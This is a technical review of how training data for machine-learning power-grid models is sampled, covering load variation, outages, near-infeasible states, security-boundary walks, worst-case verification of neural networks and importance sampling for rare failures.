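A narrower band of 20% either way is also common. Rivera and colleagues found that it varies the loads too little. They compared 10,000 examples from each of four data sets for the 118-bus grid by plotting the spread of loads, generator outputs and voltages at randomly selected buses. They did not train one model on narrow loads and another on wide ones, so their comparison does not show how much the narrow band reduces accuracy. They list tests on unfamiliar load patterns as a priority for future work.

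System-wide scaling multiplies all loads by the same factor. The total load can vary freely, but the ratio between any two towns' loads stays fixed, so all the examples lie on one straight line through the space of possible loads.

Developers can combine the two methods. *PowerModelsGAT-AI* (Ezeakunne, Tabarez and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each load by a system-wide factor between 0.7 and 1.3, a regional factor between 0.75 and 1.25 and a local factor between 0.95 and 1.05, so a single load can be anywhere from 50% to 171% of its base value. The paper groups buses into "regions" by similar nominal voltage rather than by proximity, so the regional factor does not represent a heatwave over one part of the country.

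A copula can reproduce the links found in records without being confined to the recorded hours. The developer first converts each load to a rank between 0 and 1. For example, a load higher than 90% of that town's records becomes 0.9. The copula C is the joint distribution of these ranks. Sklar's theorem, a standard result in statistics, states that any joint distribution F can be written in terms of a copula and the separate distribution Fᵢ of each load:

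F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ))

To create a new example, the developer draws a set of ranks from C and converts each town's rank back into megawatts using that town's distribution.

One simple formula for C rarely fits dozens of loads well. A vine copula builds C from copulas of two variables each. With three towns, the developer fits one copula to towns 1 and 2, one to towns 2 and 3, and one to whatever link remains between towns 1 and 3 once the load in town 2 is known. The density of the ranks is then

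c(u₁, u₂, u₃) = c₁₂(u₁, u₂) × c₂₃(u₂, u₃) × c₁₃|₂(u₁|₂, u₃|₂)

Here u₁|₂ is the rank of town 1's load among hours when town 2 has the given load. The type of dependence can differ from pair to pair. For instance, the loads in two towns may be loosely related on ordinary days but peak together in a cold spell.

A full vine copula for n loads has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 4,851 for 99 loads, so developers often treat the more remote conditional pairs as independent. Gaps in the records used to fit the copula, such as too few cold spells or no local blackouts, carry over to the samples it generates.

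OPF-Learn, a framework from 2022, is designed for variety rather than realism. As Rivera and colleagues describe it, the framework starts with a convex set of load patterns large enough to contain every pattern the grid can serve. It samples evenly from this set and tries to solve the optimal power flow problem for each pattern. When a pattern is infeasible, it computes an infeasibility certificate, a proof that rules out that pattern and others beyond it. It then removes these patterns and continues sampling from the smaller set.

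A convex set cannot match a feasible region whose boundary curves inward, so some sampled loads may still be infeasible. Uniform sampling also ignores correlations between loads. It can pair a town at its maximum load with a neighbour near zero, which is unlikely except after a local blackout. Rivera and colleagues use this method for PF∆, but they caution that representing the whole feasible space of a large grid is computationally infeasible.

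### Which outages to include

The 118-bus grid has 186 possible single-line outages, 17,205 pairs and 1,055,240 triples. Rivera and colleagues timed a conventional solver at about 0.012 seconds per solved case with two components out. At that speed, solving all the pairs for one operating point would take about three and a half minutes, and all the triples about three and a half hours. Solving the triples for 54,000 operating points would take more than 20 years on one processor.

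Grid operators can check long lists of single outages. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator, which runs part of the North American grid, checks more than 10,000 contingencies every five minutes, according to Jadhav and colleagues. Developers who also want to vary the loads usually pick outages at random.

In PF∆, four options are equally likely: removing up to two generators, removing up to two lines, removing one of each, or removing nothing. For the 118-bus grid, the training data include 18,000 ordinary examples with two components out. Even if every one of these removed a random pair of lines, they would cover only about 65% of the 17,205 possible line pairs, and the true share is lower because some of the examples remove generators. Most of the pairs covered would appear only once or twice, each time with different loads.

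Jadhav and colleagues include far fewer outages. Of their 12,000 examples per grid, 5% have a changed network, and 70% of the total are used for training. For the 118-bus grid, which has 186 lines, that gives about 420 training examples with a changed network, or just over two per line. Some of these change a transformer setting instead of removing a line.

Developers can also reserve some outages for testing. Leyli-abadi and colleagues train on 100,000 examples with at most one line disconnected, then test on 10,000 examples with two disconnected. This shows whether a model can extend what it learned from single outages to two simultaneous ones, which a random split of the data would not show.

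Random selection makes each of the 17,205 pairs of lines equally likely, even though two lines on the same towers are much more likely to fail together than two lines at opposite ends of the country. A developer can add the more likely pairs by hand, take them from the contingency lists that reliability rules require, or search for outages that push the grid towards its security boundary.

### The GridSFM recipe

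Bhan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GridSFM*, combine several of these methods. GridSFM is a neural network with 15 million parameters. Given a grid and its loads, it estimates the cheapest workable output and voltage setting for the generators. The developers trained it on 54 grids with 500 to 4,000 buses, using solved scenarios with five kinds of change:

| Change | Share of scenarios | What the program does |
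|---|---|---|
| Demand | 100% | Multiplies all loads by one common factor, typically 0.8 to 1.2, and each load by its own factor of 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Generator cost | 100% | Shuffles costs among 40% of the running generators |
| Generator outage | 30% | Disconnects one to three generators, or two to six on a 10,000-bus grid |
| Congestion | 20% | Cuts the limits of typically 10% of the lines to between 70% and 95% of their normal value |
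| Voltage | 15% | Narrows the allowed voltage range at 10% of the buses by up to 0.01 of nominal voltage at each end |

The program draws the changes independently, so only demand and costs change in about 48% of scenarios. About 6% combine a generator outage with congestion. The paper is inconsistent about how many generators are lost in an outage. Its table lists the loss of one generator in 70% of outage scenarios, but its text gives 70% for the loss of three.

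With a common factor of 0.8 to 1.2, the demand recipe gives any two loads a correlation of about 0.8. Correlated loads are more realistic than independent ones, but the recipe gives neighbouring towns the same correlation as towns at opposite ends of the grid.

The recipe contains no line outages. Bhan and colleagues expect GridSFM to be useful for screening N-1 contingencies, but they do not test it on the loss of a line. The 54 grids differ in their connections, which may help GridSFM handle a missing line.

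On 10,000 new scenarios from the 54 training grids, the cost of GridSFM's dispatch differed from the optimum by 2.45% on average. The error did not grow with grid size. (The paper's abstract appears to report this result for a 10,000-bus grid, but 10,000 is the number of scenarios.) The new scenarios were generated the same way as the training data, so this result shows how well GridSFM handles new combinations of the kinds of changes it was trained on.

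GridSFM did much worse on unfamiliar grids. Bhan and colleagues started a conventional solver from GridSFM's answers and counted how often the solver finished within 600 iterations. On a 10,000-bus grid that was not in the training data, the solver finished in none of 100 scenarios. It finished in all 100 when it began from a flat start, with every voltage at its nominal value.

After GridSFM was trained further on 100 solved scenarios from that grid, its answers also led the solver to a solution in all 100 tests, typically in less than a third of the iterations needed from a flat start. On a 6,470-bus French grid, the same further training raised the success rate from 81% to 98%, but the solver was no faster than from a flat start.

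Bhan and colleagues note that the settings that meet all the limits can form separate regions, and that the best setting may jump from one region to another as load rises. A neural network's output changes continuously, so somewhere in between it must recommend a setting that breaks a limit, however much data it was trained on. The researchers therefore train GridSFM further on a relaxed version of the problem that penalizes violations instead of forbidding them, and use a separate calculation to move its answer to a nearby setting that meets the limits.

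### Cases that the solver cannot finish

Most of these data sets omit problematic cases. Jadhav and colleagues discard every run that fails to converge or gives abnormal voltages. Huang and colleagues keep a case in their main training data only if the solver converges and no voltage is below 85% of nominal.

Training by example requires a correct answer, and an unfinished power-flow calculation does not provide one. The power-flow equations can also have several solutions, some with voltages too low for any operator to run a grid at. A filter on voltage removes these solutions with little computation.

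A solver can fail even when a solution exists. Rivera and colleagues ran the standard Newton–Raphson method from a flat start on test cases known to have solutions. It solved 95.2% of them on the 57-bus grid, 65.7% on the 118-bus grid and 43.4% on the 500-bus grid, and it failed altogether on the 2,000-bus grid. Only 600 of the 6,600 test cases for the 118-bus grid were close to infeasible, so most of the failures there were on ordinary cases. Jadhav and colleagues also use a flat start, so their filter may well have removed some workable states.

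Heavily loaded grids also take longer to solve. In tests by Bhan and colleagues on a 2,000-bus model of the Texas grid, the solver took 103 iterations to find the cheapest dispatch at normal load, but 365 when the load was less than 10% higher. A developer who stopped the solver after 300 iterations would lose the higher-load case from the training set.

The filter tends to remove stressed states. Suppose a developer generates 10,000 cases, of which 1,000 combine high load with an outage. The solver fails on 400 of these and on 90 of the other 9,000. Stressed cases then make up 6.3% of the remaining data instead of 10%, and those that remain are probably the milder ones. A controller meant to correct low voltage would have few examples of the states it must handle.

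Filtering can also inflate a coverage score. If a developer counts a cell as required only when at least one case in it converged, any cell where the solver always fails is left out of the calculation. The data set can then score 100% without any examples from that cell.

Test sets also leave out severe cases. To measure the effect of outages, Huang and colleagues solve each operating point with no lines, one line and two lines out. They choose only outages that leave the network connected, and they keep an operating point only if all three versions converge with acceptable voltages. This isolates the effect of the missing lines, but it excludes the outages that do the most damage.

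In these matched tests on grids of 150 to 270 buses, their network reconstructed hidden voltages with an average error of 0.0044 of nominal voltage when no lines were out and 0.0046 when two were out. This small difference applies only to outages that the grid could withstand. For grids of 400 to 1,000 buses, they also narrowed the range of loads and voltage settings to avoid too many infeasible cases.

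Some data sets keep more of the difficult states. When Rivera and colleagues solve their ordinary cases, they drop the limits on line flows and on voltages at load buses. PF∆ can therefore include overloaded lines, and its voltages on the 118-bus grid fall as low as 0.69 of nominal. Huang and colleagues built separate data for a network that corrects voltage problems. For most grids, they multiplied the reactive loads around a chosen location by three to six, or raised reactive demand everywhere, and kept cases where the solver converged and at least one voltage was outside its permitted band.

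PF∆ also contains cases at the point where the power-flow equations stop having a solution. Rivera and colleagues compared it with six earlier data sets and found no such cases in any of them. To find this point, they take a solved case and gradually raise all the loads and generator outputs together:

power at each bus = base value × (1 + 1.5λ)

Continuation power flow reaches cases that an ordinary solver might miss. At each step, the program predicts the next set of voltages from the current trend, then corrects the prediction with Newton's method. As the loading parameter λ increases, voltages become more sensitive to additional load, until the grid cannot carry any more. The program stores this last point as "close to infeasible" and the four points before it as "approaching infeasible".

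The method moves in only one direction from each base case and adds no states beyond the limit. Rivera and colleagues note that no benchmark yet tests whether a model can recognize that a case has no solution. In such a state, a controller might have to disconnect customers.

Training can also use failed power flow calculations. When the power flow does not converge for the settings GridSFM recommends, the model's further training penalizes the remaining power imbalance. This imbalance still indicates how to improve the settings. In a test by Bhan and colleagues on the 6,470-bus grid, models trained without this penalty almost never produced settings for which the power flow converged.

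### Accuracy on outages and stressed grids

Rivera and colleagues tested how the choice of training data affects three graph neural networks, whose internal connections follow the lines of the grid. They put each network's outputs into the power-flow equations and measured the power imbalance at each bus. The table shows the average imbalance on the 118-bus grid, in units of 100 megavolt-amperes, for CANOS-PF, the most accurate of the three networks on ordinary cases. Every version used 54,000 training examples.

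| Training data | Intact grid | One component out | Two components out | Close to infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact grid only | 0.027 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| Intact and one out | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.077 | 0.75 |
| Intact, one out and two out | 0.040 | 0.056 | 0.063 | 0.72 |
| As above, with 10% close to infeasible | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| As above, with a further 40% approaching infeasible | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
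| Only close to or approaching infeasible | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

When CANOS-PF was trained only on the intact grid, its error was 26 times as large with one component out as with none out. Adding single outages to the training data removed most of this difference and also greatly reduced the error on double outages. The other two networks improved less. Their errors on single outages fell from 0.52 and 0.68 to 0.40.

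Adding double outages to the training set as well reduced CANOS-PF's average error on them by only 18%, from 0.077 to 0.063, but the largest error at any bus fell from about 36 units to 4.5.

The average error depends on the mix of test cases. If 95% of them had come from the intact grid and 5% from single outages, the version trained only on the intact grid would have had an average error of 0.061, almost the same as the 0.059 that the version trained with single outages achieved on the outage cases alone.

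Varied training examples sometimes helped more than additional ones. CANOS-PF had an error of 0.12 on single outages after training on 18,000 examples split evenly between the intact grid, single outages and double outages, compared with 0.70 after training on 54,000 intact examples. But one of the other networks did worse with the smaller, more varied set.

None of the networks transferred well to a grid of a different size. After training on the 118-bus grid, CANOS-PF had an average error of about 1.7 on the 57-bus grid and 23 on the 500-bus grid. The conventional solver's error was about 0.00001 or less on the cases it could solve.

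Ezeakunne and colleagues had more success by training one network on 13 grids at once, with up to two branches out of service. Its average error in voltage magnitude was 0.89% on a normalized scale. When they later trained the network on a new 1,354-bus grid in the usual way, its errors on some of the original grids rose by more than 1,000%. Mixing in old examples and limiting changes to the weights that mattered most for the original grids kept the increase below 2%. A data set's coverage score cannot measure this forgetting, because the old examples are still in the data set even when the network no longer handles them.

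Huang and colleagues report power-flow errors of only 0.108 degrees in voltage angle and 0.0000038 of nominal voltage in magnitude on a 70,000-bus grid absent from the training data. Their method starts the network from an approximate physical solution, then corrects the network's output with four rounds of conventional calculation. Much of this accuracy may therefore come from the physics built into the method rather than from the variety of the training data.

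States close to infeasibility remained difficult in all the experiments on PF∆. Replacing 10% of the ordinary training examples with such states did not improve CANOS-PF's performance on them, and it quadrupled the error on the intact grid. Performance near the feasibility limit improved only when the training data also included many states approaching the limit. Training only on stressed states gave CANOS-PF its lowest error near the limit, 0.37, but raised its error on the intact grid to 0.45, more than ten times the error with ordinary training data.

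## Sampling near the limit of secure operation

Random loads and outages produce few states close to a grid's limits, and experiments on PF∆ showed that a neural network needs many such states in training before it handles them well. A developer can instead search for these states and run most of the available simulations near the security boundary.

### Why these points are worth more

Suppose a grid is secure up to some total load between 0 and 1,000 megawatts, and a developer wants to find that limit. Testing every 10 megawatts takes about 100 simulations, most of which give the same result as their neighbors. If the developer instead tests the midpoint and repeatedly halves the interval containing the limit, seven simulations narrow it to less than 8 megawatts. Stiasny and colleagues describe an earlier method that works similarly, adding operating points midway between secure and insecure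 ones.

When many quantities vary, the boundary is a surface instead of a single load, and evenly spread samples rarely land near it. Thams, Venzke and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Database Generation for Data-driven Security Assessment of Power Systems*, checked every combination of generator outputs, in 1-megawatt steps, for one pattern of loads on a 14-bus grid. Only 1,457 of about 2.5 million operating points (0.06%) lay close to the boundary. They argue that once these points are known, the rest are easy to classify. The same check on a 162-bus grid would require more than 7 × 10²⁹ points.

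The argument can fail when the secure region contains a pocket of insecure points, because the pocket has its own boundary and a search that starts elsewhere may never find it.

### Damping

To search for the boundary, a program needs a number that shows how far away the boundary is. These studies use damping, which describes how quickly power swings die away after a small disturbance. During these swings, the grid's generators speed up and slow down relative to one another, and power flows back and forth between them.

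Engineers simplify the grid's equations around one operating point and compute two numbers for each pattern of oscillation. The first, σ, is the rate at which the oscillation grows, and is negative if it shrinks. The second, ω, is how fast it oscillates. The damping ratio is

ζ = −σ / √(σ² + ω²)

At a damping ratio of 3%, each swing is about 17% smaller than the one before, so the oscillation takes almost four swings to halve. At a ratio of zero the oscillation never dies away, and below zero it grows. A grid has many patterns of oscillation, and a single growing one can bring the system down, so engineers look at the least damped pattern.

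In their dataset toolbox, Giraud and colleagues require a secure operating point to have a damping ratio of at least 3%. They treat damping ratios between 2.75% and 3.25% as the band around this boundary.

### Cutting away infeasible states

The toolbox first shrinks the space it has to search. It describes an operating point by the generators' outputs and voltages and by the loads, and most combinations of these are infeasible. To discard them in bulk, it uses a convex relaxation, a looser version of the power-flow equations and limits. Every state that satisfies the original equations and limits also satisfies the relaxation, so a state that fails the relaxation must be infeasible.

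The program begins with bound tightening, which computes the smallest and largest values the relaxation allows for each voltage and for the difference in phase angle across each line. The narrower ranges make the relaxation fit the real equations more closely, so another round can narrow them further. Giraud and colleagues run three rounds.

The next step uses separating hyperplanes. Suppose a grid has two generators, with outputs x and y as fractions of their capacity, and the program picks the infeasible point (0.9, 0.9) at random. It then finds the nearest point that satisfies the relaxation, say (0.6, 0.7). Through that point it draws a line at right angles to the direction of (0.9, 0.9), and discards everything beyond the line:

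3x + 2y > 3.2

This calculation removes 27% of the square. The proof that no feasible point lies there depends on the relaxation being convex. If a feasible point lay beyond the line, every point between it and (0.6, 0.7) would also satisfy the relaxation. Some of those points would be closer to (0.9, 0.9) than (0.6, 0.7) is, which is impossible because (0.6, 0.7) is the closest point that satisfies the relaxation. With more than two quantities, the line becomes a flat surface called a hyperplane.

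Thams and colleagues had discarded only a ball around each infeasible point, which in this example would remove about 18% of the square. *Efficient Creation of Datasets for Data-Driven Power System Applications* (Venzke, Molzahn and Chatzivasileiadis, 2019) replaced the balls with hyperplanes. On grids of 39 and 162 buses, 50 rounds left about 10% of the space with balls and about 0.001% with hyperplanes.

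They then applied bound tightening and up to 1,000 hyperplanes to 15 test cases with 3 to 500 buses. In the median case, a point drawn uniformly from the original space would land in the part that remained only about once in 14 million draws.

Such proofs could also improve a coverage score, because a hyperplane can be used to prove that an empty cell contains no feasible state. However, the "infeasible" states here include those with an overloaded line, and a controller that relieves overloads must still handle those states.

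### Walking to the damping limit

From the space that is left, the toolbox draws 4,000 starting points. For each infeasible one it also computes the nearest feasible point and keeps both, so that the two kinds are roughly balanced. It then moves the points towards the damping limit in a directed walk. If d(x) is the difference between the damping ratio at operating point x and 3%, ignoring its sign, each step is

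next x = x − α × (gradient of d at x)

The gradient shows which changes in generator output alter the damping fastest. The program estimates the gradient by changing each generator's output slightly and recomputing the damping. The step size α shrinks in the proportions 4, 3, 2 and 1 as the walk approaches the limit, so that the walk does not step over the band.

A walk can take up to 30 steps to reach the band. When it does, the program stores the point and any neighbours also in the band, then continues the walk for up to 15 more steps of the smallest size. Because the walk changes only the generators' active power, many of the points it finds break a voltage or reactive-power limit. For each of these, the program computes the nearest feasible point and checks the damping again.

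Thams and colleagues devised these walks, and their version included outages. On the 14-bus grid, their method found all 1,457 points near the boundary in under four minutes. Importance sampling aimed at the same points took 37 minutes, and the exhaustive check took more than nine hours.

On the 162-bus grid, the walks found 183,295 points near the boundary in 37 hours, compared with 901 for importance sampling in about the same time. That difference overstates the gain in coverage, because the walks are designed to collect neighbouring points, and thousands of points a megawatt apart may cover only one small patch of the boundary.

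To include outages without too much computation, Thams and colleagues guessed the most damaging single outage at each step of the walk and based the step on that outage alone. They then checked the final points against all the outages on their list, which took two thirds of the computing time on the larger grid. They left out a few line outages for which no change in generator output could make the grid secure. These omitted cases are among the worst, as are the solver failures left out of other data sets.

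They also trained a decision tree on each 162-bus data set. A decision tree classifies a point through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the flow on one line exceeds a given value. Of 90,000 new points, half from each method, the tree trained on the walks classified 85.9% correctly and the other tree 73.0%. Despite its 73.0% accuracy, the second tree did no better than chance on a correlation measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. It scored −0.09, while the tree trained on the walks scored 0.62.

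### Three data sets for each grid

Giraud and colleagues made a fuller comparison on grids of 39 and 162 buses, with loads scaled to 80% of nominal. They generated data in three ways:

- Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads points evenly along each input variable.
- Importance sampling, which started from 4,000 evenly spread points. Only 110 of these (2.8%) fell in the band on the smaller grid and 138 (3.5%) on the larger. The program fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the feasible points in the band, narrowed it, and drew 10,000 more points from it.
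- Their own method of hyperplanes and directed walks. On the two grids, 85% and 79% of its points lay in the band.

Each decision tree was trained on three quarters of a 10,000-point sample from one data set and tested on the rest. Every tree was also tested on points from the walks with damping between 2.9% and 3.1%.

The results are F1 scores. If TP is the number of secure points that the tree calls secure, FP the number of insecure points it calls secure, and FN the number of secure points it calls insecure, then

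F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

A perfect tree scores 1. The score weights both kinds of error equally, although classifying an insecure point as secure is far more dangerous. A tree that classified every point as secure would score 0.67 on a test set with equal numbers of secure and insecure points, so a score near 0.67 is poor.

| Grid and training data | Evenly spread test | Importance-sampled test | Directed-walk test | Test closest to the limit |
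|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 buses, evenly spread | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 39 buses, importance sampling | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 39 buses, directed walks | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| 162 buses, evenly spread | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 162 buses, importance sampling | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 162 buses, directed walks | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

The trees trained on evenly spread data scored 0.98 on test data drawn the same way, but only 0.67 and 0.42 close to the limit. The first test could hardly have revealed this, because if 3% of its points lie in the band, a tree can misclassify all of them and still be right 97% of the time. A larger test set drawn the same way would only have measured the same average more precisely.

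The score of 0.98 is a fair estimate for a grid that visits all its possible states equally often, which real grids don't do. At the load level in this experiment, the cheapest dispatch on both grids had a damping ratio only slightly above 3%. An operator who minimized costs would therefore run the grid close to the boundary, where these trees were weakest.

The trees trained on directed walks performed as well or nearly as well elsewhere, scoring 0.95 and 0.99 on the evenly spread tests. A developer who measured coverage by dividing the space into equal cells and counting how many contained a point would almost certainly give the evenly spread data the higher score, even though training on that data gave worse results near the limit.

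Concentrating the data near the limit was not enough by itself to improve performance there. On the 39-bus grid, the tree trained with importance sampling did slightly worse near the limit than the one trained on evenly spread data. Giraud and colleagues suggest that a bell-shaped distribution is too simple to represent the boundary. On the 162-bus grid, the points drawn from it clustered around one location and missed other parts of the boundary.

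The balance of the data also mattered. In another test on the 162-bus grid, Giraud and colleagues generated a data set with unequal numbers of secure and insecure points, then trained one tree on a random selection from it and another on equal numbers of each. Balancing raised the score near the limit from 0.59 to 0.85.

### How far the result extends

The test closest to the limit may favour the tree trained on data from the directed walks, because the same method generated the test points. Even that tree made most of its errors near the boundary. All the trees were shallow, with at most five successive splits, and a deeper model might have learned more from the evenly spread data.

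Both grids were small and had no wind or solar generation. The experiment covered only stability after small disturbances and included no contingencies. A grid can also fail after a short circuit or through a collapse in voltage, and each has its own boundary. Giraud and colleagues leave both for future work.

The walks also missed parts of the boundary they were meant to sample. In plots of two generators' outputs on the 162-bus grid, the walks covered some stretches of the boundary well and left others almost empty. They target only the damping limit, but an operating point can also be insecure because a voltage or line flow violates its limit. Many of the remaining errors at damping above 3% involved these other limits.

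On the 39-bus grid, similar plots showed secure and insecure points mixed over much of the area, so a cell defined by two generators' outputs would often contain both.

An earlier result shows the danger of using boundary points alone. Venzke and colleagues trained neural networks to classify operating points, using either the full data set or only the points from the boundary search. For the 162-bus grid with outages, the network trained on the full set was right 93.4% of the time, while the one trained on the boundary-search points was right only 31.9% of the time, worse than random guessing. For the 39-bus grid with outages, the figures were almost equal, at 81.0% and 80.4%. The boundary sets were also much smaller, so the comparison does not separate the effect of where the points were from the effect of how many there were. In the directed-walk data of Giraud and colleagues, 15% to 21%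 of the points were outside the band.

Stiasny and colleagues tested boundary sampling on a model of a planned wind power hub in the North Sea. Their neural networks used four settings of the turbines' controls to estimate the lowest damping ratio after the loss of any one turbine. Only 0.72% of 194,481 evenly spaced test points fell in the band around a damping ratio of 3%. Adding about 200 points from directed walks to a few hundred ordinary ones reduced the error in that band as much as a far larger number of evenly spread points would have.

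They also tried a way of finding points that needed less computation. They paused training, ran a million random inputs through the partly trained network, and simulated 200 of those it predicted to be near the limit. In some cases this worked almost as well as the walks. But because the points are selected using the network's own predictions, this method will miss a group of insecure states that the network classifies as stable with high confidence.

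All the studies in this section share a co-author, Spyros Chatzivasileiadis of the Technical University of Denmark, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same results from independent groups would be.

### Searching for a network's worst error

Directed walks find the places where the correct answer changes. Formal verification can find the places where a particular network is most wrong, without relying on samples. It treats the trained network as a set of equations and searches the whole input region for the largest violation of a limit.

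For a network of ReLU neurons, the search can be exact. Take the neuron that computes max(0, 2L − 3W − 1) from load L and wind W. Its sum s = 2L − 3W − 1 lies between −4 and 1. The verifier introduces a switch b, which is either 0 or 1, and replaces the neuron's output z with four linear conditions:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ b, z ≤ s + 4(1 − b)

If b is 1, these conditions force z to equal s, and if b is 0, they force z to be zero, as in the neuron. Encoding every neuron this way turns the network into the constraints of a mixed-integer linear program, a type of optimization problem for which good solvers exist. The solver can then search, for example, for the loads at which the network sets a generator's output furthest above its capacity. If the solver finishes, no input in the region can produce a larger violation than the one it found.

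*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) used this approach to obtain the first worst-case guarantees for neural networks that choose generator settings, on grids of up to 300 buses. The guaranteed worst case was up to ten times as large as the worst case found by conventional methods. The worst predictions lay at the edges of the training region, and training on a wider region than the one under test reduced the guaranteed worst case.

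A developer can feed these worst cases back into training. In *Enriching Neural Network Training Dataset to Improve Worst-Case Performance Guarantees*, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2023) paused training every 200 iterations to find the loads that caused the largest violation of a generator limit. Adding a single point might have little effect on the network, so they ran a second optimization to measure how far around that point the violation stayed nearly as large. They then drew 1,000 new training points from that neighbourhood. They penalized the network for breaking the power-flow equations and limits at these points, which saved the time needed to compute the correct generator settings.

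They compared this with a network that received 2,000 extra random points at the start. On four grids of 39 to 162 buses, the worst violation fell steeply with the targeted points. With the random points, it fell only slightly on two of the grids and rose during training on the 57-bus and 162-bus grids. The networks had only three layers of 20 neurons, but their 60 on/off switches still allow about 10¹⁸ combinations. A solver can rule out most of these without checking each one, but the work grows quickly with the size of the network.

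Another option is to add the worst violation to the training loss, so that no extra points are needed. *Minimizing Worst-Case Violations of Neural Networks* (Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis, 2022) did this by solving a mixed-integer program at every training step, which was slow. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) replaced the exact search during training with a fast calculation that bounds each neuron's output between straight lines. This gives an upper bound on the worst violation, though the true value may be much smaller. The faster calculation made it possible to train networks for grids of up to 793 buses. On the largest grid, training took 28 hours instead of 20.

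The table compares networks that predict every voltage on the grid, trained with and without a penalty on this ceiling. It gives the largest violation in 5,000 test cases and the ceiling that a more thorough verifier proved afterwards, both as multiples of a reference value, which for voltage is the nominal voltage.

| Grid and limit | Training | Worst in tests | Proven ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
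| 57 buses, line current | Standard | 0.00 | 10.96 |
| 57 buses, line current | With penalty | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 793 buses, voltage | Standard | 0.01 | 53.0 |
| 793 buses, voltage | With penalty | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 793 buses, generator active power | Standard | 0.75 | 3,820 |
| 793 buses, generator active power | With penalty | 0.76 | 4.66 |

On the 57-bus grid, neither network overloaded a line in any of the 5,000 test cases, so the tests showed no difference between them. Only the network trained with the penalty has been proven never to overload a line. On the 793-bus grid, the penalty slightly increased the worst voltage violation found in the tests but reduced the proven upper bound on the violation by a factor of about 150.

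The true improvement is probably smaller than these ratios. The verifier ran for at most 300 seconds on the larger grids and often stopped before finding the true worst case. The penalty also makes a network easier to analyse, so part of the fall comes from a tighter calculation rather than smaller errors. A possible voltage violation of 0.35 is still far too large for a real grid. Generator settings are less of a concern because an operator can simply cut them back to the allowed range, but voltages and line currents depend on the state of the whole grid.

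The proofs cover loads between 60% and 100% of nominal on a grid with all its lines in service. They also require a limit that can be expressed in equations simple enough for the verifier to search. Stiasny and colleagues found the calculation of damping after an outage too complex for this. They could prove that their neural network would classify every point in a certain region as stable, but they still needed simulations to check whether that classification was correct.

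## Estimating the probability of rare failures by simulation

Many failures are too complex for formal verification because they appear only as the outcome of a long simulation, such as a transformer that is still overloaded ten seconds after a short circuit. The developer then treats the controller and the grid together as a black box, choosing a scenario, running it, and recording whether it ends in failure.

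### Finding failures and measuring how often they occur

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* separates three tasks. Falsification looks for any scenario that fails. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failing scenario with the highest probability. Failure probability estimation adds up the probabilities of all the failing scenarios:

P = Σ p(x) × I(x)

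Here p(x) is the probability that scenario x occurs in operation, and I(x) is 1 if the controller fails in that scenario and 0 otherwise. For continuous quantities such as load, the sum becomes an integral.

Search algorithms for falsification and most-likely failure analysis are guided by a score that falls as a scenario gets closer to failure, such as the smallest margin left on any line. They can find a failure in far fewer runs than random simulation, but they do not estimate the failure rate. Suppose controller A fails in a single scenario, which has a probability of one in 100,000, while controller B fails in 1,000 different scenarios, each with a probability of one in a million. Falsification finds a failure in both, and most-likely failure analysis makes A look worse because its likeliest failure is ten times as probable as any of B's. Yet B's total probability of failure is one in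 1,000, which is 100 times A's.

A claim such as "fewer than one failure per million scenarios" requires an estimate of the failure probability P. *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis* (Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues, 2023) argues that certification should rest on this probability, since nobody is likely to build a real robot that never fails.

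### The cost of plain random simulation

The simplest estimate of P comes from drawing N scenarios with their real probabilities and counting the failures. This is plain Monte Carlo simulation. Each run contributes 1 with probability P and 0 otherwise, so its variance is P(1 − P), and the average of N independent runs has a standard deviation of √(P(1 − P)/N). Dividing by P gives the relative error:

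relative error = √((1 − P)/(P × N))

so N = (1 − P)/(P × (relative error)²)

Estimating a failure probability P with a relative error of 10% takes about 100/P runs, enough to produce about 100 failures. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* that estimating a failure probability of one in a billion would take 100 billion runs. The 3/n limit takes fewer runs, but it gives only an upper bound on P and requires that no run fails.

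For example, let x be the error in a wind forecast, scaled to follow a standard normal distribution. Suppose the controller fails whenever x exceeds 4. The true failure probability is about 3.2 in 100,000, so estimating it with a 10% relative error takes about 3.2 million runs, nearly all of which pass.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws scenarios from a different distribution q, called the proposal, in which failures are common. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the failure probability unchanged:

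P = Σ p(x) × I(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × I(x)

The last expression is an average over scenarios drawn from q, with each failure counted at a weight of p(x)/q(x). The developer can therefore estimate it from N such scenarios:

estimate of P = (1/N) × Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

The estimate is correct on average for any proposal that gives every possible failure some chance of selection, but its error depends heavily on the proposal. The ideal proposal would draw only failures, in proportion to their real probabilities. Every weight would then equal P, so a single run would give the exact answer. Constructing this proposal requires already knowing P, but it is a useful target to approximate.

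In the wind example, the developer can draw x from a normal distribution centred on 4 instead of 0. About half the draws now fail, and the weight is

p(x)/q(x) = e^(8 − 4x)

A draw at x = 4 counts as 0.00034 of a failure and one at x = 5 as only 0.0000061, because the proposal makes the second case far more common than it really is. The relative variance of one weighted run is

e¹⁶ × Pr(x > 8)/P² − 1 ≈ 4.5

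where Pr(x > 8) refers to the original distribution. Dividing by 0.1² gives about 450 draws for a 10% relative error, about 7,000 times fewer than plain simulation needs.

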